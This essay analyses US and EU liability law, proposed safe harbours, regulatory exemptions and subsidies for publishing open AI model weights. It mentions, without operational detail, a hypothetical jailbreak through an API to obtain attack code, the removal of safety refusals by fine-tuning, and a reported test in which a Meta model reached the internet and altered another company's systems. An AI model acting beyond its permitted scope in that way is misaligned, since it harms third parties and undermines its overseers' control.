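American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal trial court in Florida held at an early stage that a chatbot is one. A Missouri appeals court said the same of Lyft's ride-hailing app. A California court ruled in 2023 that social media platforms are not products, but let negligence claims proceed. All three cases were about applications or platforms that people used directly. A file of weights does nothing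 until someone runs it, so a developer that publishes weights could argue that it published information, not a product.

A free download can still count as commercial, because the Restatement includes businesses that give products away to promote something else they sell. A cloud company, for example, might publish a model because people who use it will need to rent computers, a strategy known as "commoditizing the complement". Ramakrishnan thinks products liability arguably covers such a release, and almost certainly does not cover one without a commercial motive. Amazon would therefore be more exposed than the Allen Institute for AI. Extending the rule to non-commercial releases could create a risk for hobbyists, because it applies to everyone in the chain of distribution and someone who put the model into a free app might also be liable.

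A product can be defective because the manufacturer made a particular item wrongly, because the design is too dangerous, or because the warnings are inadequate. The first kind of defect does not fit, since every copy of the weights is the same. A warning would not have deterred the stranger who misused the model, so the claim would have to rest on the design.

California's version of the test would help the patient, because once she has shown that the design was a substantial factor in her injury, the firm has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and that design's cost and disadvantages. But a safer design is hard to identify here, because a model that cannot find security flaws is also useless to the people who fix them. Ramakrishnan adds that developers discover weights through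 an automated search more than they design them. Asking a jury about an "alternative design" is likely to confuse it if the real complaint is that the developer did too little testing.

The firm would also argue that the fine-tuned model was no longer its product. It could point to cases in which courts refused to hold the maker of a sound component liable for a dangerous product that someone else built with it. The patient would reply that this kind of fine-tuning was foreseeable.

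The design-defect test balances risks against benefits much as negligence does, so a design-defect claim might add little to a negligence claim. Some scholars would go further and make developers pay for certain harms however careful they were. Ramakrishnan objects that, under a general rule like this, a developer would have to pay if its model taught someone to program well and that person used the skill to become a hacker. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would use different rules for different AI harms, including negligence, products liability and strict liability.

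### The same attack through a closed service

Suppose instead that the firm had kept the weights private, and the stranger had used the model through its API, using prompts to trick it into ignoring its training. The firm could have screened his requests and closed his account, and might have been careless about either. The patient could complain about the firm's conduct up to the day of the attack, as well as its decision to release the model. If an automated monitor had flagged the stranger and nobody had acted, she would have a strong case.

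Causation would also be easier to prove. The firm's logs might show which account requested the attack code and when. The police might use them to find the stranger, giving her someone else to sue. If the firm charged for access, it could hardly deny that it was acting commercially, although it might argue that it sold a service and not a product.

A closed service makes injury less likely but leaves a victim better placed to sue. Ramakrishnan says this gives developers a perverse incentive to release weights openly, which is riskier. Negligence law partly corrects this incentive, because choosing the riskier option without a good reason can itself be careless. Strict liability would not correct it, because a developer's reasons would be irrelevant and an open developer would still benefit whenever victims could not identify its model.

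### The paper trail

Nobel and colleagues argue more broadly that present law encourages the wrong kind of openness. A developer that publishes dangerous weights can use the defences above, and victims may never trace the harm to it. But if it opens its logs, system prompts or safety tests, it leaves a "paper trail" that plaintiffs can use to prove negligence. They therefore think publishing weights may be the form of openness with the least legal risk, even though outsiders most need the other disclosures.

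The points in the first half of this argument vary in strength. The economic loss rule protects closed developers just as well, and their terms of service also contain disclaimers. Neither defence stops a physically injured stranger from suing. Lack of control does distinguish open developers from closed ones, but it is only a partial defence. The difficulty of tracing harm is the most convincing point, at least for attacks carried out in secret. It matters less when the victim used the model herself and kept a record of the conversation.

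A developer gets less protection from liability by keeping a safety test private than by never running it. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, so the developer will probably have to hand over the test once someone sues. Secrecy helps mainly before a suit, because a victim who does not know about the test may not realise that she has a claim.

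Ramakrishnan is particularly concerned that liability tempts developers not to look for problems in their models. Test results can help to prove that a model caused harm and that the developer knew of the risk. That knowledge can lead to punitive damages, which a court adds to punish the defendant. Makers of cars and chemicals face the same temptation, but regulators can compel them to test and disclose. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI developers.

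Records can also help the defence. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a pending suit over a young ChatGPT user's suicide that Ramakrishnan cites, OpenAI has pointed to the mental-health tests it ran before releasing GPT-4o and the results it published. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation lowers a responsible developer's liability. They cite nuclear security research, including work with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that good governance records can do this. The comparison is imperfect, because nuclear operators have a regulator that requires records. Documentation is most useful to a developer whose tests went well. A developer that found a serious danger and released the weights anyway would look worse than if it had kept no record, although a jury might also blame a developer for not testing.

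All this suggests that the expected damages, L, are usually lower for publishing weights than for offering the same model as a service. Lawsuits give developers a stronger reason to withhold safety tests than to withhold weights, so the second premise's claim about deterrence looks weak when applied to weights.

Even a developer that wins a lawsuit has to pay its lawyers, and Nobel and colleagues point out that small open projects often lack the money or insurance for a long case. Uncertainty about how courts will rule could also make developers overcautious. These worries are more plausible for a volunteer project than for Alibaba or Amazon, which can afford to defend themselves, although their wealth also makes them more attractive to sue.

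### American rulings and bills

No court appears to have decided whether a developer that publishes weights is liable when a user of those weights injures someone. The leading injury cases, including *Garcia* and *Raine*, are against companies that run chatbots as services. Meta has won a ruling in the copyright case over its training books, but that case was about copying the books, not publishing the weights. The absence of rulings could mean that open developers face little legal risk, that few serious injuries have occurred, or that victims could not identify the model.

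The AI LEAD Act, which US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. Developers could be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise about the system, or selling it in an unreasonably dangerous condition. A deployer that substantially modified a system could be liable as if it were the developer. The bill would largely settle whether AI is a product, but an injured person would still have to identify the model involved, and its developer could still blame modifications made by someone else.

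AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* lists California, New York, Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Vermont among the states that have tried to codify or expand developers' liability for misuse or modification by others. The article warns that such reforms would discourage open releases of the most capable models. Even if it is right, its objection is to new liability and does not show that existing law deters anyone.

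### European law

The EU relies more heavily on strict liability. Its *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for certain harms from defective products whether or not they were careless. Software counts as a product and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers, so Hyperdimensional's statement that the EU's rules leave out AI systems is wrong. Victims can claim for death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data, but not for purely financial loss.

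The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December by the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). Models already on the market, such as Amazon's Ergo, stay under a 1985 directive whose definition of "product" did not make clear how far it covered software.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI under national law. The EU abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note. People suing for negligence still have to rely on each country's own rules, which the new Product Liability Directive leaves in place.

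The Directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies "outside the course of a commercial activity". Putting software on a public repository does not by itself make it commercial, and the EU generally presumes that non-profit organisations are not acting commercially. Charging a price is commercial. So is asking for users' personal data, unless the developer uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. The Directive also says that companies can supply a product commercially without charging for it. The table applies these rules to four kinds of release.

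| Release | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| A university publishes a fully open model for free | Excluded |
| A company publishes an open model to attract customers to its paid hosting service | Covered, because the free supply serves a business |
| A company publishes weights for business reasons but restricts who may use them | Covered, because the licence is not free and open-source |
| A manufacturer builds the university's model into a medical device | The manufacturer is liable for defects in the model, and the university is not |

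The second row is the least certain. Companies will probably contest it because the Directive's examples of commercial supply do not include publishing a model to promote another service. Those that publish only weights may face a further problem, because the Directive describes free and open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared. It does not specify how this applies to a model whose training code is secret.

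Even if the Directive covers the firm in the hospital case, the patient must show that the model was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts consider "reasonably foreseeable use", which the Directive's preamble connects with lawful behaviour. The firm would argue that a criminal attack is not such a use. The patient might do better to sue the maker of the infusion pump. If the pump had a security flaw that made it defective, its maker remains fully liable even though a hacker exploited the flaw.

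Fine-tuning also complicates liability. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, becomes the manufacturer of the new version. But a change is within the original manufacturer's control if that manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and an open licence permits everyone to modify the model. Read literally, this rule could make a commercial developer liable for defects that other people introduce. A court might well decide that a general licence is not consent to every change, especially if the licence forbids criminal use.

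European claimants also depend less on documentary evidence. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. If the case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The developer can rebut either presumption. These rules help claimants understand a model more than they help them find out which model a criminal used.

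Foreign developers may be hard to hold liable in practice. A victim can sue the importer or the developer's representative in the EU, but a model that people download directly from a Chinese website may have neither.

Where the Directive does apply, neither a licence nor national law can limit what the developer owes an injured person. A European government that wanted to shield commercial open-weight developers from these claims would first have to persuade the EU to change the Directive.

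## Shields, safe harbours and exemptions for open releases

American legislators have far more freedom than European ones to shield developers from liability, since Congress can override state tort law and each state can rewrite its own. Lawyers and think tanks have proposed several shields and safe harbours to them. EU lawmakers and the White House have exempted some open models from regulatory duties or reviews that closed models face.

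### What a shield does to precautions

Suppose a developer plans to publish a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million. The developer could halve that chance by spending $3 million on testing and data filtering, reducing the expected harm by $5 million. The precaution is worth taking because it saves society $2 million more than it costs.

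Whether the developer takes it depends on how much of the harm the developer would have to pay for. The table assumes that, without a shield, courts make a developer pay for all the harm, up to the value of its assets.

| Developer | Expected damages without the precaution | Expected damages with it | Saving | Spends the $3 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich enough to pay in full | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million | Yes |
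| Has $50 million in assets | $0.5 million | $0.25 million | $0.25 million | No |
| Protected by a shield | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | No |

The developer with $50 million cannot lose more than that, however large the disaster. Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof. Liability gives it almost no reason to prevent a very large harm, so shielding it changes little, while shielding the rich developer removes an effective incentive. A real developer might take the precaution even without liability, to protect its reputation or because it does not want to hurt anyone.

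A safe harbour could require the $3 million precaution as a condition of protection. The rich developer would agree, since its expected costs would fall from $8 million (the precaution plus $5 million in damages) to $3 million. The smaller developer would not spend $3 million to avoid $0.5 million in expected damages. Lower legal fees would make the offer more attractive, but no developer would spend more to qualify than its legal risk was already costing it.

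### The American proposals

R Street's proposal, by Haiman Wong, requires the least of developers. Its liability shield would give developers of low-risk models the broadest protection, with no duty to test or disclose. Wong argues that clearer legal boundaries would encourage people to build things. Wong separately recommends voluntary federal guidelines, which could include a checklist of tests to run before release. Congress could make that checklist a condition of the shield.

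Deciding which models are low-risk would be hard. A tutoring app's risk is fairly obvious, but people can use the weights of a general-purpose model to learn chemistry or to plan a poisoning. If Congress went by the developer's stated purpose, developers would call their models educational to qualify. Going by tested capabilities would be more reliable, but it would give the least protection to the most capable models, whose release advocates most want to encourage.

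Nobel and colleagues want safe harbours for the transparency that people need to audit and improve AI systems, rather than for the release of weights. They would combine these with penalties for recklessly distributing dangerous components. The penalties might be narrower defences when someone suffers physical or emotional harm. They also want the law to recognise arrangements between fully open and fully closed, such as letting auditors inspect an unpublished dataset. Presumably, a closed developer could qualify for protection by opening its safety tests, but releasing weights alone would not be enough.

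This is a research agenda rather than a draft law, and it leaves difficult questions for whoever writes one. If a developer publishes a list of its model's weaknesses, a hospital that uses the model without reading the list may itself be careless. Nobel and colleagues note that courts have not settled when published information creates a duty to read it, and that a deployer may be unable to check a model properly if other components remain closed.

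Atkinson opposes special treatment for open models but allows one narrow safe harbour. To qualify, a developer would have to be a non-profit whose main purpose is scientific research. It could release its models and data only for non-commercial use, under licences that require people who adapt them to share the results on the same terms. Only verified researchers could access them. Groups that do not meet these conditions could ask "an appropriate democratic body" for an exemption. Atkinson is mainly concerned with copyright, privacy and breach of contract rather than physical injury, so a developer that trained only on licensed or public-domain material might not need the safe harbour.

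The public could not download a release that met these conditions, so it would not be open-weight in the usual sense. Even Ai2, Atkinson's former employer, lets anyone download its OLMo models and use them commercially. Ai2 once created a stricter licence, ImpACT, which required users to report risks and let Ai2 publicly name those who misused its work. Atkinson doubts that a ban on commercial or military use would deter many researchers, and he seems right. His conditions would therefore preserve much of the research value of open weights but almost none of their value to competition, since no start-up could build a product on the model.

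*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, would give developers an antitrust safe harbour without changing injured people's legal claims. The leading American developers want such a safe harbour so that they can cooperate against security threats, including model theft and distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a more capable one. The proposal would require developers that use the safe harbour to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each version had passed an independent risk evaluation. American open releases are currently one-offs, so a company that builds on one cannot count on a successor. This is one reason many companies choose Chinese models.

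Antitrust law makes cooperation between rival firms awkward. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, and judge most others by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, as Lawfare explains. According to Just Security, the law is so unclear that companies' lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at rival firms about security problems.

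The safe harbour would therefore be worth something to developers, but perhaps less than they would lose by publishing. The Manhattan Institute accepts that a suitable model would have to beat Chinese alternatives, be safe enough to publish, and pose no threat to existing firms' intellectual property, and that few models may meet all three conditions. A developer that cared more about its secrets than about cooperation could decline the offer. If developers accepted, the risk would fall mainly on their customers, because firms allowed to discuss security could end up coordinating prices or release dates.

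### Certification for open and closed developers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a liability shield that would give open releases no special protection. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety and security standards. Developers could choose to be certified by one of these bodies, which would audit them every year. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models. It would lose this immunity if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body revoked its certificate. It could still face claims over its own use of its models and claims under statutes such as civil rights law.

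Developers might choose the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the immunity of every developer that the certifier had approved. Ball also suggests weaker versions of the protection. For example, the immunity could end above $500 million of property damage, so the rich developer in the table would still have a reason to prevent the $1 billion disaster. Or the law could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

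An open-weight developer would struggle to meet some of the standards Ball has in mind, such as monitoring how people use a model. Ball admits the solution is unclear but suggests that open-weight models could have their own certifiers and standards, which could focus on what a developer does before release.

Ball argues for immunity partly by comparing AI with other basic technologies. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and nobody expects an electricity company to pay for crimes committed with electricity. But Ball points out that many of these industries are among the most heavily regulated in America. The comparison therefore supports immunity in exchange for oversight, as in this certification scheme, better than it supports R Street's shield, which has no such condition.

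### The EU's exemption

The EU's AI Act has separate open-source exemptions for AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, and for the general-purpose models inside them. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, shows that the exemption for systems has almost no effect. It excludes prohibited systems, high-risk systems, and those that interact with people or generate content. The remaining systems are ones such as spam filters, on which the Act imposes no duties anyway. Atkinson is therefore wrong that open-source developers are exempt from the Act's rules on telling people they are dealing with an AI and on marking AI-generated content.

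The exemption for general-purpose models removes some real duties. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* sets them out, and the table below summarises them. ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI.)

| Duty | Ordinary open-source model | Open-source model with "systemic risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including how the developer trained and tested the model | Exempt | Applies |
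| Give information to companies that build the model into their systems | Exempt | Applies |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Exempt | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Applies | Applies |

Models with systemic risk are those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their developers must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from hackers, whether or not they publish the weights. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each parameter the model uses on each token, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the threshold. The largest open-weight models of late 2026 probably exceed it, so the exemption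 mostly benefits developers of smaller models.

The EU's exemption also depends on the licence. Slaughter and May explain that, under European Commission guidelines, a licence fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires companies with many users to get separate permission. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence would fail because it requires this of companies with more than 700 million users. Atkinson's safe harbour requires a ban on commercial use, so a release that qualified for it could not also qualify for the EU's exemption.

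Developers also lose the exemption if they charge for the model or make money from it in other ways. Under the Act's preamble, which DATUREX reproduces, this covers selling technical support or other services related to the model, including through a software platform. Uploading a model to a public repository does not count by itself. Read literally, the rule could deny the exemption to a company that publishes weights for free and sells hosting for them, as several of the main open-weight developers do.

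EU lawmakers justified the exemption partly by saying that open-source models already tend to be very transparent, but developers often disclose little beyond the weights. The Act therefore gives some developers a reason to publish weights while letting them document less about how they made the models. The public loses less information than it may seem, because the exempt documentation is mainly for regulators and business customers.

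The EU AI Act still covers high-risk uses when the model is open. If a company builds an open model into a medical device, the device must meet the Act's requirements. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026, and most duties on high-risk systems now start in 2027 or 2028.

### The White House's exemption

In August 2026 it emerged that the White House had left open-weight models out of a new voluntary programme for evaluating AI models before release. According to Tech Brew, the programme tests cyber capabilities and covers only closed, "state-of-the-art" models that pose a national security risk. The White House did not explain the exclusion. One likely reason is that anyone can remove the safeguards from a published model, so reviewing those safeguards might be pointless.

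MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, also attributes the exclusion of open models from review to a campaign by the chip company Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association, against proposals to restrict Chinese open models. MacCarthy agrees that a general ban would be a terrible idea, but doesn't think this justifies exempting open models from review. He calls the review programme "voluntary in name only", because companies that refuse to cooperate could face export controls or other intervention.

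MacCarthy's central objection is that publishing a model's weights does not make it less dangerous. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why this plan should let Meta skip tests on version 1.2 that it should run on version 1.1.

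His answer to the problem of removable safeguards is that people can also strip them from closed models, by fine-tuning or distillation. This is only partly convincing, because the developer of a closed model can cut off customers it catches doing so. A better answer is that reviewers can remove the safeguards instead of testing them, and measure what the model can do. That information is more valuable before an open release than before a closed one, because nobody can withdraw open weights.

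MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail a review. He argues, against critics, that a ban on open weights could be enforced because most people get such models from platforms like Hugging Face or run them on large cloud companies' computers, and American law can reach both. Enforcing a ban on models hosted abroad would require cooperation with other countries, particularly China.

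In *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke*, Oktenli defends the exclusion. He argues that a model in a repository can't act until it is connected to passwords, browsers and live networks as an agent, so the government should concentrate on testing these connected systems, especially those that a developer controls. This supports testing agents as well as models, but it is a poor reason to treat two equally capable models differently. Oktenli also writes that "capability should trigger scrutiny", a principle that would cover any sufficiently capable open model.

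The exclusion may even put open developers at a disadvantage in court, because a closed developer that passes a government review can show the jury the result as evidence that it took care.

### Free gifts and small projects

Choi's comparison with charitable immunity counts against any shield justified by the generosity of open developers. American courts began abandoning that immunity in the 1940s, partly because charities could buy insurance and partly because the rule made each injured person an involuntary donor. A shield for open models would make victims of misuse involuntary donors in much the same way. Choi accepts that donating a model can be generous and useful to society, but thinks developers who do so should still have to take due care.

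*Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) compares donated code with donated food and blood. Judges gave food and blood donors no special treatment, but legislatures later created limited safe harbours. A 1996 federal statute, for example, protects people who donate food to non-profits in good faith, unless they are grossly negligent. Most states treat the supply of blood as a service rather than a sale, which rules out strict liability but still allows negligence claims.

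Advocates of open models could reply that this history supports them, because legislatures protected donors when the public needed what they gave. That argument is fairly strong for a university or a group of volunteers, but much weaker for Alibaba or Amazon, whose free models attract customers to their paid services. Neither precedent would protect a developer that published a model it knew was very dangerous, since that would probably be gross negligence.

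The main argument for protecting open developers is that litigation is expensive. Nobel and colleagues fear that the cost could crush community projects and leave the market to large incumbents.

This is a reason to protect small developers, open or closed, rather than large open ones. Even that could be risky because, as in the precaution example, developers with few assets already have the least reason to prevent a large harm. A small team is unlikely to train a very dangerous model from scratch, but it can cheaply remove the refusals from someone else's model and publish the result. A shield for small open projects might cover that.

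If legal fees are the problem, legislators could reduce them without abolishing the claims. They could let judges dismiss weak cases against small developers before the expensive exchange of documents. Nobel and colleagues also consider moving some of the responsibility to hosting platforms or deployers. Courts could hold platforms liable for misuse they could have foreseen and prevented, or expect deployers to read a model's documentation more carefully when the stakes are higher. Either change could backfire, since platforms might drop useful models and deployers might avoid open ones.

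Another objection is that a legal privilege for openness encourages companies to relabel what they already do. Atkinson notes that Ai2 used the word "research" 30 times in a submission on AI to the US Copyright Office, and suspects that open developers stress science partly because the law favours it. He expects similar trouble with any privilege for "responsible" AI, because companies such as Microsoft write their own definitions of responsibility. Regulators can write a fairly strict test for licences, as the EU's guidelines do, but that test does not require developers to publish their training data or safety results.

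### The case for strict liability

By contrast, the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should apply strict liability to training and deploying the most advanced AI systems, as they do to abnormally dangerous activities like blasting with dynamite. He thinks negligence law is too weak because courts tend to ask whether a developer skipped a particular precaution, and seldom whether it should have built or released the system at all.

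To address the problem of developers that cannot pay, Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, and would let courts award punitive damages after a smaller accident if it showed that the developer had risked a much larger one. Suppose the developer with $50 million had to insure against the full $1 billion. A fair premium would be $10 million without the precaution and $5 million with it, so taking the $3 million precaution would save the developer $2 million overall. The insurer can offer the lower premium only if it can check that the developer took the precaution, so insurers would have a reason to demand the test results that developers now keep to themselves.

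In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Liability for AI Harms*, Weil considers how to divide responsibility among open and closed model developers, the companies that build applications, and users. He also wants society to keep the benefits of AI.

We can add the benefits of publication to the example. Suppose publication is worth $4 million to the rich developer and $20 million to everyone else. With the precaution, the costs are $3 million plus $5 million in expected harm, so society gains $16 million overall. The developer's own result depends on the legal rule:

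- Under strict liability, it would gain $4 million and pay $8 million, so it would not publish.
- Under negligence, it would take the precaution and owe no damages. It would gain $1 million and publish.
- Under a shield, it would publish without the precaution and gain $4 million. Expected harm would be $10 million, so society would gain $14 million instead of $16 million.

Ramakrishnan's emphasis on benefits to outsiders matters here because strict liability can prevent a valuable release unless the government also pays the developer for some of those benefits. However, the example does not support a shield, because an ordinary negligence rule already leads the developer to publish and to take care.

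That result assumes that judges and juries can tell which precautions are reasonable. Ball doubts this, because they have no special knowledge of AI and award very different sums for similar harms. He also argues that any liability for misuse would in practice be strict for open-weight developers, because a plaintiff can always say that keeping the weights private would have been safer. But negligence law does not require the safest possible choice. In the example, keeping the model closed would sacrifice $24 million of benefits to avoid $5 million of expected harm, so a court that counted those benefits should not require it. Courts may undercount them, however, because the people who benefited, unlike the injured person, are not parties to the case.

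### Evidence from other industries

The most relevant evidence comes from medical implants. In the 1980s an American company called Vitek made jaw implants that contained Teflon, for which DuPont supplied the raw material. Many implants broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had earned only a few cents on each implant. DuPont won most of its cases but spent heavily on lawyers. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants were multiplying at about the same time. Several large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

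*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, compares patents on medical implants with patents on other medical devices, before and after legal risk rose for suppliers of implant materials around 1990. Patenting of implants fell by about a third relative to other devices, a drop that can be attributed to the increased risk if nothing else affected the two groups differently. The suppliers' own patenting of these materials did not change significantly.

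Liability can therefore badly harm people who depend on a supplier, even when it hardly affects the supplier. This is a serious argument for protecting open-weight developers. DuPont could easily give up a tiny market, and a company that earns nothing directly from its weights could just as easily stop publishing them. Thousands of start-ups and researchers would then lose a free input. But the study examines an actual surge of lawsuits, and open-weight developers have faced nothing like it. It also counts patents, which are an imperfect measure of useful innovation and reveal little about safety.

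Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects companies that supply materials and parts for implants. A supplier can still be liable if it also made or sold the implant, or if its material did not meet the agreed specifications. Suppliers can ask a court to dismiss the claims against them early, which saves legal fees. If a patient wins against the manufacturer but is unlikely to collect the full sum, the court can bring a dismissed supplier back into the case if its negligence contributed to the injury.

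A patient with a faulty implant can normally still sue its manufacturer, but the patient in the hospital attack could not find the stranger who misused the model. A shield for the developer might therefore leave her with little recourse. The Act would be a better basis for a narrower rule that protected a developer when an identifiable, insured company built the developer's weights into a product.

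Reducing liability can also discourage innovation. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found that medical device patenting fell after American states limited damages for medical malpractice, plausibly because doctors had less reason to buy technology that prevents injuries. A liability shield for AI developers might similarly reduce demand for safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

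Shielding manufacturers from liability can make users more careful. A 1994 law ended most claims against the makers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) found that planes became less likely to have accidents after passing that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. Pilots have an obvious reason to avoid crashes, and a company that uses a model in its own business might have a comparable reason to prevent harm, but a criminal with a downloaded model does not.

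Ball cites vaccines as a case where ordinary lawsuits worked badly. Vaccine makers were among the many American businesses that could not obtain or afford insurance in the 1980s, and Congress set up a compensation programme as an alternative to suing. According to estimates Ball gives, about 85 per cent of the programme's spending reaches victims, compared with roughly half of the money from tort cases. But people injured by vaccines gave up claims in return for access to a fund. Ball's scheme for AI has no fund, so a victim of misuse would lose her claim against a certified developer and get nothing in exchange.

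### Conditions that would buy disclosure

A developer will accept a safe harbour that requires disclosure if the legal risk it removes outweighs the burden of disclosure. Since closed developers probably face more legal risk than open ones, a safe harbour available to both might produce more disclosure from closed developers. To get open developers to accept as well, legislators could increase the legal risk of declining, for instance by stating plainly that a developer may be negligent if it publishes dangerous weights without adequate tests.

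The required disclosures could include the results of dangerous-capability tests run with the model's refusals removed, the code and prompts needed to repeat them, and any serious risks that the developer found but did not fix. The developer would have to publish these before or with the weights. It would lose its protection if the information was false or left out something important, much as a supplier of implant materials loses its protection if its product fails to meet the specifications.

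The law would also have to address developers' fear that their safety tests will be used as evidence against them. American courts already refuse to treat a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, so that people aren't discouraged from making repairs. A similar rule could prevent plaintiffs from using a published safety test to claim punitive damages. It should still let them argue that the results were alarming enough that the developer should have kept the weights private, because otherwise a developer could avoid responsibility for a reckless release by accurately disclosing the danger.

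Liability protection could end above a fixed amount of harm, as in Ball's weaker version, and developers that could not pay for harm beyond that amount would have to carry insurance. This would preserve the incentive to prevent disasters while sparing developers most ordinary litigation. The insurance requirement would apply only to developers whose models had shown dangerous capabilities, so a volunteer project with a harmless model would be exempt.

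A shield against misuse claims would probably not persuade developers to reveal their training data, because the lawsuits they fear over that data are mostly about copyright. Protection from copyright suits might persuade them, but authors would bear the cost. Small projects that face almost no legal risk would have little reason to disclose more in exchange for legal protection, so a government that wanted them to would probably have to pay them.

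## Subsidies and tax incentives for open models

Fear of lawsuits is one part of the second premise. The other is that developers publish too little because other people get much of the benefit. Public money might help with this second problem, which legal protection does not address.

### The public-goods argument

Economists call something, such as street lighting, a public good if one person's use leaves no less of it for others and it is hard to exclude people who have not paid. Companies tend to supply too little of such goods because they cannot charge everyone who benefits. Published weights largely fit the definition. A million people can run copies of the same model without leaving less for anyone else, and although a licence can forbid some people to use it, the developer seldom knows who they are.

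Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built a proprietary model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, takes the example from a report that two US House committees published in November. Anysphere saved the cost of training a base model, and its customers presumably gained too. Moonshot does not automatically receive a share of those gains, because the model is free to download.

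Ramaswamy and Perault argue that open-source tools lower research costs for everyone who builds on them and make it easier to start a company. They cite research by the economist Frank Nagle that values open-source software at $8.8 trillion. NVIDIA's open letter of July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, similarly credits open-source software with creating a shared foundation of knowledge. NVIDIA sells chips used to run open models, so it would gain if there were more of these models.

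Companies and volunteers wrote most of that $8.8 trillion worth of software without a subsidy, so its large total benefit does not prove that there is too little of it. The benefit to outsiders, however large, is also no reason to pay a developer that would publish anyway.

Many developers already publish their model weights for their own gain. Li Zixuan of the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) said in an interview that the company's flagship model was closed in 2024, but that the success of DeepSeek's R1 changed its leaders' minds. Publishing made the company famous while its paid API still brought in revenue, and American customers would not have trusted a Chinese API on its own. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, use the interview to show that Chinese firms have reasons to publish even without government pressure. They also note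 that ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed and that Alibaba held back Qwen 3 Max to sell access through its API.

### Where the shortage might be

The shortage is clearest among fully open models, which commercial developers rarely release. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) says that creating powerful models now costs more than university laboratories and federally funded researchers can afford. Universities cannot recover the cost as Alibaba can, because they have no hosting business to promote.

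The Manhattan Institute observes that the leading American developers also do not publish their older models, partly because they fear that rivals would distil them. Publishing these models would take almost no computing power, but it might considerably weaken the developers' competitive advantage, so a modest subsidy would probably not persuade them to do it.

Open-weight start-ups' trouble raising money may also contribute. Arcee AI, an American company with about 30 employees, trained its open-weight model Trinity Large for roughly $20 million. Besides doubts about revenue, Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* reports that Joe Floyd, an early investor in Arcee, repeatedly heard another excuse from fellow investors, that Arcee's success would hurt their stakes in Anthropic or OpenAI.

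Investors who doubt a company's revenue are making an ordinary commercial judgement, and they may be right. Their conflict of interest is a better argument for public support, because it could deprive a promising company of funding. But some open-weight companies can still raise money. Reflection AI, another American open-weight company, raised more than $2 billion, including a large investment from Nvidia, before releasing its first open model.

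### Tax incentives

No country appears to have enacted a tax incentive that depends on publishing an AI model. Ordinary tax relief for research goes to both open and closed developers. Legislators could tie relief to openness in several ways, which differ greatly in value. For example, a developer might spend $100 million on a model and pay corporation tax at 21 per cent, the American federal rate.

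A tax credit directly reduces the tax a company owes. A 25 per cent credit for open releases would be worth $25 million to a developer with $100 million in eligible costs. A start-up that makes no profit owes no tax, so it would not benefit for years unless the government paid the credit in cash. The law would need to define "open" and the eligible costs. Otherwise, a company that trains ten experimental models and publishes one could claim for all ten.

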